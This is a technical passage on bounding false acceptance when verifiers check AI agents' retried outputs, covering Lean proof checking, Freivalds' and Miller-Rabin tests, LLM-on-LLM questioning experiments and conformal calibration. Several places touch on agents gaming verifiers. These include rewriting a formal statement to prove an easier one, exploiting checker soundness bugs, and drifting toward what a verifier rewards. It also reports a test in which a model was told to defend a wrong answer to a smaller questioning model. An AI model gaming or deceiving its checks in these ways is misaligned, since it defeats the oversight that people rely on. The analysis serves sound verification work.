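| Check | q | Passes for the 1st candidate | Passes for the 1,000th | What acceptance supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | 0 | 1 | 1 | The formal statement has a proof |
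| Primality test with a random base | 1/4 | 4 | 14 | The number is prime |
| Matrix product tested with a random vector | 1/2 | 8 | 27 | The product is exactly right |
| Random input to a program | 0.9 | 51 | 175 | The program fails on fewer than 10% of inputs |
| Random draw from 100 requirements | 0.99 | 528 | 1,833 | All 100 requirements hold |

### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean takes a formal statement and a proof written as code, and checks whether every step follows from the axioms. If the checker has no bugs, an invalid proof never passes, so q is zero. An agent can then submit any number of invalid proofs without using any of its error budget.

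On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, too soon for anyone to have read it. The certification distinguishes several meanings of "checked in Lean." Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that wrote this statement. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly, and several checkers accepted the proof. A library could still include what it claims to prove as an axiom, so Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also listed the axioms behind the main theorems and found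 only Lean's three standard ones.

The value of zero also depends on the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) links to two reports from August 2026 on soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, the component that checks proofs. Such bugs can let a false proof through. An agent that found one would have a wrong candidate that passes every time, and rerunning the same kernel wouldn't catch the error. Lean therefore now comes with four more checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a formal proof that its checking method is consistent. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent and doesn't cover compiler bugs, so a version in a second programming language guards against those. Breitner, who supervised the work, has not seen an agent try to exploit a soundness bug unless asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

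A valid proof of the wrong statement is a more common problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, examines the 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and the checker worked correctly. But a loop that accepted any paper with valid Lean code would have accepted these as fully verified.

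Further checks can't eliminate the risk that the formal statement misses the intent, but retries don't have to increase it. If someone other than the agent sets the statement before the run, the risk is the same after one try or a thousand. If the agent is allowed to rewrite the statement along with the proof, each retry is another chance of a mismatch, because an agent that can't prove the intended statement may well succeed with an easier one.

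### A random test for matrix products

An exact check can take as much computation as the work it checks. Suppose an agent claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with d rows and d columns. Multiplying A by B again takes about d³ multiplications by the usual method, while a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 takes about 3d². The test draws a random vector t of zeros and ones, computes A(Bt), and compares the result with Ct.

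If C is correct, ABt and Ct always agree. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. If every other entry of t is held fixed, changing the k-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the j-th entry of Dt by a nonzero amount, so Dt can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, regardless of where the error is or how small it is.

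For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the 27 passes required of the thousandth candidate take about 81 million multiplications, while multiplying the matrices again takes a billion. Choosing the entries of t from more possible values reduces the number of passes required. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and each entry of t is equally likely to be any number from 0 to p − 1, at most one of the p values for the k-th entry lets a wrong product pass, so q falls to 1/p. With p = 101, the thousandth candidate needs only four passes.

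The bound depends on drawing t after the agent submits C. An agent that knew t could add any nonzero matrix D with Dt = 0 to the correct product, and this wrong answer would pass every time.

### Random draws from a list of requirements

Many tasks require a correct candidate to meet every requirement on a list. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc use the example of a conference schedule with ten sessions. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions must avoid both a speaker clash and a room clash. These 10 availability requirements and 90 clash requirements give J = 100. A schedule with a conflict violates at least one requirement, so checking one chosen uniformly at random finds a violation with probability at least 1/J, which gives q = 1 − 1/J.

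With a check this weak, the first candidate needs 528 passes, although checking each of the 100 requirements once would settle the question. Never drawing the same requirement twice helps only a little. After n different requirements have passed, the evidence is J/(J − n), which reaches 20 only after 95 of the 100 have passed. To reach a threshold of 200, the loop has to check all of them.

Sampling from a list saves work only if every wrong candidate violates many requirements. If each wrong candidate must violate at least m of them, q falls to 1 − m/J. Freivalds' test works well because a single wrong entry in C is detected by at least half of all vectors. With an ordinary list of requirements, a wrong candidate may violate only one, so the loop should check them all if it can. In either case, the list must be complete and the agent must not be able to influence it.

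### Random inputs to a program

Programs usually have too many possible inputs to list completely. In the earlier example, q = 0.9 follows from defining a wrong program as one that fails on at least 10% of random inputs, so acceptance limits the program's failure rate but doesn't show that the program is correct. The failure rate is defined over the distribution from which the loop draws its inputs.

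Real inputs may follow a different distribution from the test inputs. If no input is more than ten times as likely in real use as in the tests, a program that fails on fewer than 1% of test inputs fails on fewer than 10% of real ones. There is no bound if users send inputs that the tests never include. For example, one function in Stroebl and colleagues' experiment wrongly rounded decimals down, and tests using only random whole numbers would never have exposed the error.

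The loop also needs a way to judge each output, such as a slower reference program. If the reference contains an error, the loop accepts programs that reproduce that error, just as it would with an error in a formal statement.

### When the checker can make mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc mainly study how a person should decide whether to believe a language model. The model defends one fixed claim, such as that the schedule has no conflicts, and the person has time for a limited number of questions. Before asking each question, the person fixes its false-pass bound q. A pass multiplies the evidence by 1/q, and a single failure ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest acceptable probability of believing a false claim.

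People also make mistakes when they carry out checks. Let c be a lower bound on the probability that the person carries out a check correctly, whatever the model has answered. A false claim then fails with probability at least c(1 − q), even if every botched check ends in a pass. The update therefore uses a larger bound in place of q:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, for example, q̄ is 0.55, and each pass multiplies the evidence by 1.82 instead of 2.

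The soundness theorem guarantees that a false claim reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model follows, even if it has unlimited computing power and adapts each answer to everything said before. The proof applies Ville's inequality as before, with q̄ in place of q.

The theorem's condition on c is strict because the bound has to hold after every possible history, including one in which the model gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse the person. Zhang and colleagues point out that an average success rate across people or tasks doesn't establish such a bound.

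People would also rather follow up on whatever looks suspicious than ask random questions. The paper's "anchored" construction allows both. In each round, with a probability λ fixed beforehand, the person asks a random question that exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ. Otherwise, the person may ask anything. The model sees the question but not how it was chosen. Even if the person's own questions never expose anything, a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − λρ, or 1 − cλρ after allowing for mistakes. Each pass counts as the same amount of evidence, whether or not the question was random.

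A verifier for an agent's code could mix random tests with targeted ones in this way. If half of the tests were random, the first candidate in the earlier example would need 104 passes instead of 51. But about 52 of those passes would be on random tests, so the loop could just as well count only the random tests and use the targeted ones for screening.

### The cost in rejected true claims

A review that needs n passes accepts a true claim only if the claim passes every round. Suppose that, whatever happened before, the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least a and the person carries out the check correctly with probability at least c. Then the review accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. Requiring more passes lowers the risk of believing something false, but it also lowers this guaranteed minimum.

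The two aims are incompatible for the conference schedule. With λ = 0.2, c = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the person would need 1,663 passes, and the probability of doing that many checks correctly could be as low as about 10⁻⁷⁶. Asking only random questions would reduce the number to 332, still far more than the 20 rounds the example allows.

In a second, more successful example, a person checks a product of two 20 × 20 matrices modulo 101 and should accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time. Multiplying the matrices directly is exact in principle, but the person is assumed to do it correctly only 93.8% of the time, which gives a false-acceptance bound of 6.2%. Five rounds of Freivalds' test with zeros and ones lower the bound to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91.1% of the time. Four rounds would miss the target for false acceptance, and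 six would miss the target for accepting correct products. The test's advantage depends on invented figures for how hard each task is. Direct multiplication also met both targets when Zhang and colleagues halved its assumed difficulty.

These theorems cover one review of one claim, and the paper leaves open the error over repeated cycles of revision and review. Setting δ for the k-th candidate to its share α_k of a total error budget limits this error. But the stricter thresholds make the checker's mistakes more harmful. With q = 0.5, c = 0.9 and a total budget of 1%, the first candidate needs nine passes and the thousandth needs 31. If the checker's mistakes also make correct candidates fail, a correct candidate passes all nine checks only 39% of the time and all 31 only 4% of the time.

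Wald's test avoids most of this loss and can use the same bound of 0.55 for wrong candidates. If correct candidates pass each check 90% of the time and the lower threshold is 0.05, the test accepts at least 95% of them, even at the thousandth candidate. On average, it needs about 18 checks if the first candidate is correct and about 60 for a correct candidate at position 1,000.

### Simulations with a model in the person's place

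Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second, usually smaller model questions the first. The first model answers a multiple-choice question and lists claims in support of its answer. The second accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges its weakest point. An answer counts as accepted here only if the first model never changed it. The simulations used questions from GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

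| Questions | Answering model | Questioning model | Wrong first answers accepted | Correct first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
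| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted correct answers more than four times as often as wrong ones. On the harder questions, it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, so its acceptance was no longer evidence of correctness. A likely reason is that it lacked the knowledge to check the claims, but the data can't confirm this.

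In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet was given the correct answer and told to argue for a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defense, the count rose to 18, a difference that could easily be chance.

None of these runs tests the theorems. The questioning model did not follow prescribed checks or accumulate evidence toward a threshold, and it could accept without asking anything. The simulations involved no people, so they can't be used to estimate c either. Testing two ways of lying can't establish a bound that holds for every way of lying, and a model acting as judge generally has no proven q.

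### Searching for a prime number

Cryptographic software has long used a retry loop with a proven q. To find a large prime, it draws a random odd number, tests it, and draws another if the number fails. Near 1,024 bits, a common size, about one odd number in 355 is prime, so a run takes a few hundred candidates on average. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is composite (not prime).

The usual check is the Miller–Rabin test. For an odd number n, write n − 1 as 2ᵉ × d, where d is odd. One round picks a random base a between 1 and n − 1, computes the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n, and then squares it up to e − 1 times, keeping only the remainder each time. If n is prime, either the first value is 1 or one of the values is n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly composite.

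For n = 91, which is 7 × 13, n − 1 is 2 × 45, so the test computes only one value. With base 3, the remainder of 3⁴⁵ is 27, which is neither 1 nor 90, so 91 fails. Of the 90 possible bases, 18 would have let it pass. Monier and Rabin proved that fewer than a quarter of the bases let an odd composite number pass, except when the number is 9. A prime always passes, so each pass with a new random base multiplies the odds that the number is prime by at least 4.

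A common target is an error probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. For a single candidate this takes 40 rounds, since 4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰. If every candidate got the full budget, the bound after 1,000 candidates would be only about 2⁻⁷⁰. With shares of 1/(k(k+1)), the k-th candidate needs

40 + ½ log₂(k(k+1))

rounds, rounded up. This is 41 for the first candidate and 50 for the thousandth, so protecting the whole run costs about ten extra rounds on the number that the loop finally accepts. Composite numbers cost little, because each survives for at most 4/3 rounds on average. A run in which the thousandth candidate is the first prime takes at most about 1,380 rounds on average, including the last 50.

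### Random candidates and hostile ones

For randomly drawn numbers, even 41 rounds is far more than necessary, because very few composite numbers come close to the worst case. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance proved in 1993 that a random odd number of b bits that has passed t rounds is composite with probability less than

b^(3/2) × 2^t × t^(−1/2) × 4^(2 − √(tb)),

for t between 3 and b/9. For 1,024 bits and three rounds, this is below 2⁻⁸⁹. It is the probability that an accepted number is wrong, which doesn't depend on the number of tries when all candidates come independently from the same distribution. Three rounds per candidate therefore keep the whole run below 2⁻⁸⁰ with no limit on retries and no division of the budget.

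The saving depends on where the numbers come from. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) studied numbers chosen by an attacker, for example a server that supplies the prime for an encrypted connection. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, set its default number of rounds with the formula for random numbers, which calls for fewer rounds as numbers get larger. The documented error rate was below 2⁻⁸⁰, but they constructed 2,048-bit composites that passed with probability 1/16, the worst case for two rounds. They note that an attacker can keep sending such numbers to software that silently rejects bad ones. At 1/16 per try, one is more likely than not to pass within 11 tries.

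Some libraries had no valid bound because the bound of 1/4 applies to random bases, and theirs were predictable. GNU GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, started its random number generator from the same state every time, so its bases depended only on the number under test. Albrecht and colleagues built a 1,024-bit composite that passed the first 15 rounds, the minimum GMP recommended. Other libraries, including Cryptlib and LibTomCrypt, took their bases from a fixed list of primes. The researchers' composites for these libraries passed every base on the list, so no number of rounds could expose them.

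An AI agent that proposes candidates after reading its earlier failures may make mistakes that don't resemble random numbers, even if it isn't hostile. The bound of 1/4 holds however the candidates are distributed, whereas an average-case formula requires knowing their distribution. The primality test that Massimo and Paterson built in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing* also has an error guarantee for every input. It takes only the number to be tested, so the developer can't choose the number of rounds.

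Albrecht and colleagues recommended the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round with a different kind of test. No known composite number passes it, but no one has proved that none exists, so it gives no value of q for the budget rule.

Checking enough fixed bases can also give an exact answer. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every odd composite n fails for some base up to 2(ln n)². Alpöge's Lean library also proves this hypothesis, so checking all of those bases now determines whether a number is prime, with q = 0 and no randomness. For a 1,024-bit number, this takes about a million rounds, compared with 50 random rounds for the thousandth candidate.

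## Thresholds calibrated on past failures

For most agent output, no check has a proven bound on how often it passes wrong work. A project's test suite is fixed, and nobody can prove how often a model acting as judge makes this error. Developers can instead estimate a bound from past work. They collect old candidates, identify the wrong ones with a slower, more reliable method, and look at how the verifier scored them. A guarantee built on such data holds only if new failures resemble the old ones, and an agent that learns from the verifier's verdicts may fail in new ways.

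### Ranking a score among past failures

Suppose a verifier gives every patch a score, and a developer has the scores of 99 patches that turned out to be wrong. A new patch scores above 95 of them, and the other four score at least as high as it does. Its conformal p-value is (1 + 4)/(99 + 1), or 5%. With n past failures, the general formula is

p = (1 + number of past failures with at least the same score) / (n + 1).

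If the new patch is also wrong and its score is exchangeable with the other 99, it ranks in the top five of the 100 with probability 5%, and ties can only lower that probability. The 5% limit holds even if the verifier is bad, but then correct patches rarely get small p-values either, so the loop accepts few patches.

A small p-value is evidence that the new score doesn't belong with the old ones, which can happen for more than one reason. *WATCH* (2025), a method for monitoring deployed models, uses small conformal p-values as a sign that the data have changed. In a retry loop, a patch may stand out from past failures because it is correct or because the agent now makes mistakes that the verifier scores higher.

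Feedback can easily make wrong later drafts more likely to pass than the past failures were. Suppose the 99 past failures are all first drafts, and one of them passed all 30 of a project's tests. A fifth draft that passes every test then has a p-value of 2%. If 30% of wrong fifth drafts pass every test, that p-value greatly understates the risk of accepting one.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same general reason why conformal guarantees are hard to keep for agents: each step depends on the history, and earlier decisions change the distribution of later states. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), Prinster, Stanton and colleagues proved that conformal prediction can in principle be extended to data with any kind of dependence. They call the most general version exceedingly impractical to compute, and their usable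 algorithms cover particular kinds of shift.

### The whole run as the unit

The candidates within a run aren't exchangeable, but whole runs may be. If the tasks come from one source, and the same agent works on them with the same feedback and the same cap of ten candidates, nothing distinguishes today's run from last month's. A developer can then take each past failed run, meaning one that never produced a correct candidate, and record the highest score in it. This gives one number per run. With n such numbers in ascending order, the threshold is the one at position

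k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and the loop accepts the first candidate that scores above it. On a new task that the agent can't solve, the highest score of the run is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α.

With 99 failed runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. With 19 runs, it is the highest score. With fewer than 19, position k doesn't exist, so the loop can never accept anything. At α = 1%, the rule needs at least 99 failed runs.

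This limits acceptance on unsolvable tasks, measure (d) in the earlier list of errors. To limit false acceptance on all tasks, measure (b), the developer can record the highest score that a wrong candidate reached in each past run. The logged runs must continue up to the cap, because a log that ends at the first pass omits the wrong candidates that would have come later.

*ENCP* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that follow written directions through a building. It takes one maximum per journey and assumes exchangeability between journeys, but not between the steps of one journey. A proof in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) helps explain why adaptive behavior within a unit doesn't break exchangeability between units. The system in that paper decides how many answers to sample for each question based on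 the answers so far. The scores of different questions remain exchangeable as long as this decision doesn't use the correct answer.

The resulting guarantee is an average over tasks and over possible sets of past runs, so the error rate may be higher for a particular set. With 99 past failed runs and α = 5%, there is about a 9% chance that the chosen threshold has a true error rate above 8%. The method is also not useful if wrong candidates often get top scores. If five of the 99 runs contain a wrong candidate with a perfect score, the threshold is the perfect score, and no candidate can exceed it.

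A threshold calibrated on runs of ten candidates doesn't give the same guarantee for runs of twenty. If the second ten candidates behaved like an independent new run, the chance of a false acceptance on an unsolvable task would rise from 5% to 9.75%. It could rise much further if the agent keeps learning what the verifier rewards, and runs that stopped at ten contain no information about whether it does.

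Past runs also stop being representative when the model, prompt or tools change. Iyengar found that fixed tests passed a larger share of wrong programs when stronger models wrote them, so an upgrade can push the scores of wrong candidates above an old threshold. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews further evidence that findings about calibration change from one model or benchmark to another. The threshold must then be recalibrated on new failures, which take longer to collect as agents improve. An agent that fails on 5% of tasks needs about 2,000 tasks to produce 99 failed runs.

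### E-valuator: calibrating a likelihood ratio

The pattern of scores in a run carries information, so the highest raw score may not be the best summary of the run. A run that scores 0.9 after two low scores may be less promising than one that has scored 0.8 throughout. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses past runs to learn how to weigh such patterns. It monitors an agent at work and stops runs that seem likely to end in a wrong answer.

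It splits the labelled past runs into two halves. On the first half, it trains a simple classifier for each step, which estimates from the scores so far how likely the run is to succeed. It then converts this estimate into a density ratio, which is the likelihood ratio of Wald's test with wrong runs in the numerator:

M = P(scores so far, if the run fails) / P(scores so far, if it succeeds).

By Bayes' rule, M equals the odds of failure given the scores, divided by the odds of failure without them. If 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, the odds of failure have risen from 2/3 to 4, so M is 6.

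If the ratios were exact, M would be an e-process against the hypothesis that the run will succeed, and by Ville's inequality a threshold of 1/α would be valid. But the ratios are estimates, so Sadhuka and colleagues use the second half of the data to set the threshold at a high quantile of the highest M in each successful run. They also raise the threshold to guard against an unlucky set of past runs, so that its true error rate stays below a target with high probability. This requires more data than the simple quantile. With the settings in their experiments, a 5% limit needs at least 116 successful runs in the second half, and a 1% limit needs 765.

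The experiments used six sets of questions and three agents. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Claude Haiku 3.5 scored the runs of an agent that searches for answers. It was a weak verifier, giving a successful run a higher score than an unsuccessful one only about 65% of the time. The table gives the results when the method may stop at most 40% of successful runs.

| Method | Successful runs stopped (limit 40%) | Unsuccessful runs stopped |
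|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Raw score, stop below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |

The density ratio and the calibrated threshold both contributed. The same kind of threshold applied to raw scores caught fewer than half as many failures. Without calibration, the estimated ratio went slightly over the limit on this dataset and some others. Stopping bad runs early also saved some computing. On a set of mathematics problems, the agent used 84% of the original tokens, while its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

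This guarantee limits the wrong kind of error for a retry loop. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so α limits how often the method rejects successful runs. On HotpotQA, the method accepted 22% of unsuccessful runs, and the theory doesn't limit that rate. To limit false acceptance, a loop has to swap the hypotheses, an option that Sadhuka and colleagues mention in a footnote. The null hypothesis is then that the run is wrong, the ratio is inverted, and the threshold comes from past unsuccessful runs. If the loop can accept a candidate midway, it must also record the highest ratio at any wrong candidate, because the label of the final answer doesn't show whether an earlier one was right. All of the paper's experiments use the original hypotheses.

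Such a threshold is needed even when the verifier's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a verifier accurately assigns 99% of candidates a 99.5% probability of being correct and the rest a 50% probability. A loop that requires a probability of at least 99% then accepts about half of all wrong candidates, because 0.495% of all candidates are wrong with the high score and 0.5% are wrong with the low one. Only 0.5% of accepted candidates are wrong, but that is measure (c), which depends on the mix of tasks. Sadhuka and colleagues use the reverse of this example to show that accurate probabilities don't limit how often good runs are rejected.

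### A separate test for each attempt

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, limit false acceptance directly. They compare each of the agent's candidates with candidates from the same attempt number in past runs, such as its fifth with past fifth candidates. Those past candidates were also written after four verdicts, so feedback doesn't make the comparison unfair.

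Let m be the number of past runs whose candidate at this position was wrong. A scoring rule learned from the data gives the new candidate a value L and the past wrong ones values L₁ to L_m, with higher values for scores that look more like those of correct work. The evidence is

E = (m + 1) × L / (L + L₁ + … + L_m).

If the new candidate is wrong, it is exchangeable with the others. The m + 1 candidates' shares of the total add up to 1, so the new candidate's share averages 1/(m + 1) and E averages 1. E is therefore an e-value, even if the scoring rule is poor.

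The loop gives each attempt k a share α_k of its error budget α and accepts candidate k if E reaches 1/α_k, which keeps the probability of a false acceptance within α. The earlier proof for divided budgets required a bound that holds given every possible history. Here the bound only needs to hold on average over histories, because the past runs went through the same kinds of histories in the same proportions. The guarantee therefore covers the average task, and the risk can be much higher on a task where the agent is unusually good at getting wrong candidates past the verifier.

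The paper's full procedure can accept several candidates and controls their false discovery rate. It assumes that the number of rounds is fixed and that the past runs come from the same distribution as the new one. It also needs a lot of data, because E can never exceed m + 1. Splitting a 5% budget equally over ten attempts gives each a threshold of 200, which requires at least 199 past wrong candidates at every position. Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge that fixed shares can be conservative, and use a second batch of labelled runs to enlarge them as far as the data allow. They tested the method on protein design, using a fast structure predictor as the verifier and the slower AlphaFold 3 as the truth.

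### Cho and Sun: a pool of convincing failures

Cho and Sun's release wrapper compares new scores with a deliberately tough set of past failures and adds up moderate evidence over a run. It doesn't assume exchangeability. They tested it on MBPP+, the extended version of MBPP, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct writing ten programs for each problem. The verifier's score was the share of 30 visible tests that a program passed, and they used 70 hidden tests to determine whether the program was correct.

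1. Before deployment, the agent writes candidates for similar tasks, and a stronger check finds the wrong ones. A pool keeps only those with the highest scores. Here it held 170 wrong programs, the top 55% of 309.
2. During a run, the loop gives each new candidate a rank p-value with the formula for conformal p-values, using the pool as the past failures. Since 24 programs in the pool passed all 30 visible tests, even a perfect score has a p-value of 25/171, or 14.6%.
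3. The loop converts p into an e-value with a calibrator and multiplies its evidence by the result. The factors in the paper correspond to 0.406/p^0.7, with a maximum of 4.06. A perfect score multiplies the evidence by 1.56, and 29 passes out of 30 multiply it by 1.185. With 26 passes, the evidence shrinks by 5%.
4. The loop accepts the current candidate when the evidence reaches 1/α, and abstains if this hasn't happened after ten candidates.

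The guarantee depends on a condition that Cho and Sun call failure-side calibration dominance. On an unsolvable task, whatever has happened so far, the probability that the next candidate reaches any given score must be no higher than the share of the pool that reaches it. Each p-value is then valid given the history, the evidence is an e-process, and the probability that the loop ever accepts a candidate on an unsolvable task is at most α.

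Keeping only high-scoring failures makes this assumption more plausible. Cho and Sun checked several pools of failures against 88 wrong programs from ten other tasks. P-values of 20% or less should occur at most 20% of the time. With all 309 failures in the pool, they occurred 42% of the time, because the many easy failures made ordinary scores look unusually high. They occurred 22% of the time with the top-scoring 65% of failures and 11% with the top 55%. But these are averages over ten tasks, and the assumption applies to every step of every unsolvable task.

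The main experiment used 178 other tasks. Cho and Sun treated 30 of them as unsolvable because none of the ten programs was correct. The table compares their method with accepting the first candidate whose p-value is at most α, and with two rules of thumb. One accepts a program when the model was confident while writing it, and the other accepts when two scores in a row are high and nearly equal.

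| Rule | α | Accepted on 30 unsolved tasks (all wrong) | Accepted on 148 solved tasks | Wrong among those 148 tasks' acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun | 20% | 1 | 119 | 0 |
| Cho and Sun | 10% | 0 | 114 | 0 |
| Cho and Sun | 5% | 0 | 110 | 1 |
| First small p-value | 20% | 2 | 147 | 4 |
| First small p-value | 10% or 5% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Confident model | – | 23 | 116 | 14 |
| Stable score | – | 7 | 138 | 4 |

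At α = 10%, no single score can justify acceptance, because even a perfect score has a p-value of at least 14.6%. By accumulating evidence across candidates, the loop still accepted on 77% of the solved tasks, after about six candidates on average. The observed error rates are low, but they come from only 30 tasks. Even with no false acceptances in 30 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 9.5%.

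Any such rule also depends on how well the verifier separates solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Cho and Sun prove that the acceptance rate on solvable tasks can exceed the rate on unsolvable tasks by at most the total variation distance between their records, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two kinds of task. If that distance is 0.6 and α is 5%, no rule can accept more than 65% of solvable tasks.

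More labelled data may not help when the verifier is weak. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* calibrated a stopping rule for four model verifiers. For three of them, the rule came within 2.8 percentage points of its result with the true error rates. For the fourth, which had a discrimination of only 0.03, enlarging the sample from 120 to 300 moved one estimate from 0.27 to 0.077, further from the true value of 0.609. The paper recommends using a conservative fallback rule for such verifiers instead of fine calibration.

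### Evidence about the task, not the candidate

Cho and Sun's null hypothesis is that the task is unsolvable, so the loop can combine evidence from different candidates. But rejecting this hypothesis doesn't show that the current candidate is correct, because evidence that one candidate is correct can't carry over to the next.

Their task Mbpp/643, which asks whether a word contains the letter z away from its ends, shows the difference. The first program was correct, the next three were wrong but passed 29 of the 30 visible tests, and correct and wrong programs then alternated. The evidence reached 7.5 after the seventh program and 8.9 after the eighth, which was wrong. At α = 10%, the threshold is 10, which the evidence passed at the ninth program, which happened to be correct. At α = 12.5%, the threshold is 8, so the same rule would have accepted the wrong eighth program. This wouldn't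 violate the guarantee, because the task is solvable.

The low error rate on solved tasks in the table therefore comes from the agent's accuracy, not from the theory. Between 81% and 86% of the programs at each step were correct on those tasks, so a loop that runs until the evidence is strong will usually stop at a correct program. With an agent that solves tasks only occasionally, more of the accepted programs could be wrong at the same α.

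### A wrong program that keeps its score

One of Cho and Sun's examples contradicts the dominance assumption on an unsolvable task, where the guarantee should apply. The task, Mbpp/74, is to check whether a list of words follows a given pattern. All ten programs were wrong, yet each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Cho and Sun present this as a success because the evidence reached only 5.47 and the loop abstained at α = 10%.

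Each of these scores multiplied the evidence by about 1.185, so after n programs it would have been 1.185ⁿ, which grows without limit and passes 10 at the 14th program. A loop with a limit of 20 candidates would therefore have accepted a wrong program. A smaller α would only have delayed the error, to the 18th candidate at α = 5% and, if the limit were raised to at least 28, to the 28th at α = 1%.

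The assumption requires that a program on this task reach 29 passes at most 21% of the time, whatever came before, because 36 of the 170 programs in the pool did. But after several programs in a row with the same score, the next is almost certain to have that score too. The repeated scores were therefore not new evidence, and the protection came from the ten-step limit.

The other results in the paper fit this calculation. At α = 20% the threshold is 5, which the evidence on Mbpp/74 first exceeds at step 10. The table's only false acceptance at α = 20% also came at step 10, so it must be this task. Cho and Sun also tried a more aggressive way of converting p-values, under which 29 passes multiply the evidence by about 1.31. The evidence on Mbpp/74 would then first exceed 5 at step 6 and first exceed 10 at step 9. They report one false acceptance at each of these thresholds, at those same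 steps.

A wrong program that passes all 30 visible tests would be worse. If the agent kept submitting it, the evidence would exceed 10 at the sixth step, well within the limit. The pool contains 24 such programs, so they aren't rare. The results for α = 10% imply only that none of the 30 unsolved tasks had enough of them.

Calibrating on whole runs would avoid treating ten copies of one mistake as ten separate observations. If agents often repeat a high-scoring mistake, past failed runs include those repetitions and end with high evidence. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the highest evidence in each failed run therefore accounts for them, as long as new runs have the same length and come from the same agent. This approach would require a higher threshold or reject more correct work.

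### When the calibration drifts

Cho and Sun also calculate what happens if the dominance assumption is slightly wrong. Let M now be the largest factor by which one score can multiply the evidence. Let ε be the largest total variation distance, at any step, between the actual distribution of p-values on an unsolvable task and the one assumed in calibration. The probability of accepting anything on an unsolvable task within T steps is then at most

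α(1 + Mε)^T.

The derivation starts with a factor whose average is at most 1 under the assumed distribution. Moving probability ε from outcomes where the factor is 0 to outcomes where it is M raises the average by at most Mε. The average factor at each step is therefore at most 1 + Mε, whatever happened in earlier steps. Dividing the evidence after t steps by (1 + Mε)ᵗ restores the property that Ville's inequality requires, and undoing the division gives the bound.

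Cho and Sun illustrate how slowly the bound grows by setting M to 1, which gives growth of about ε per step. But with M = 1, no score can raise the evidence above its starting value of 1, so the loop accepts nothing and the bound is unnecessary. Evidence can grow only if M is greater than 1, as in their case study, where a perfect score has a factor of 1.56 and the function allows factors up to 4.06.

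With M = 2, ε = 0.05 and α = 5%, the bound grows by 10% per step. It reaches 13% after ten steps and exceeds 100% after about 32, which makes it uninformative. Keeping the bound below 10% for 100 steps would require an ε of about 0.0035. A developer would have to know the distribution of p-values after every history to within about a third of a percentage point, which is far more precise than an estimate from a few hundred past failures can be.

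The bound covers small, steady errors in calibration, but the error on Mbpp/74 was large. Once the score had settled, almost all the probability lay on a single p-value, so ε was close to 1. At α = 10%, the bound would exceed 100% by the third step.

### Calibrated rules that limit other errors

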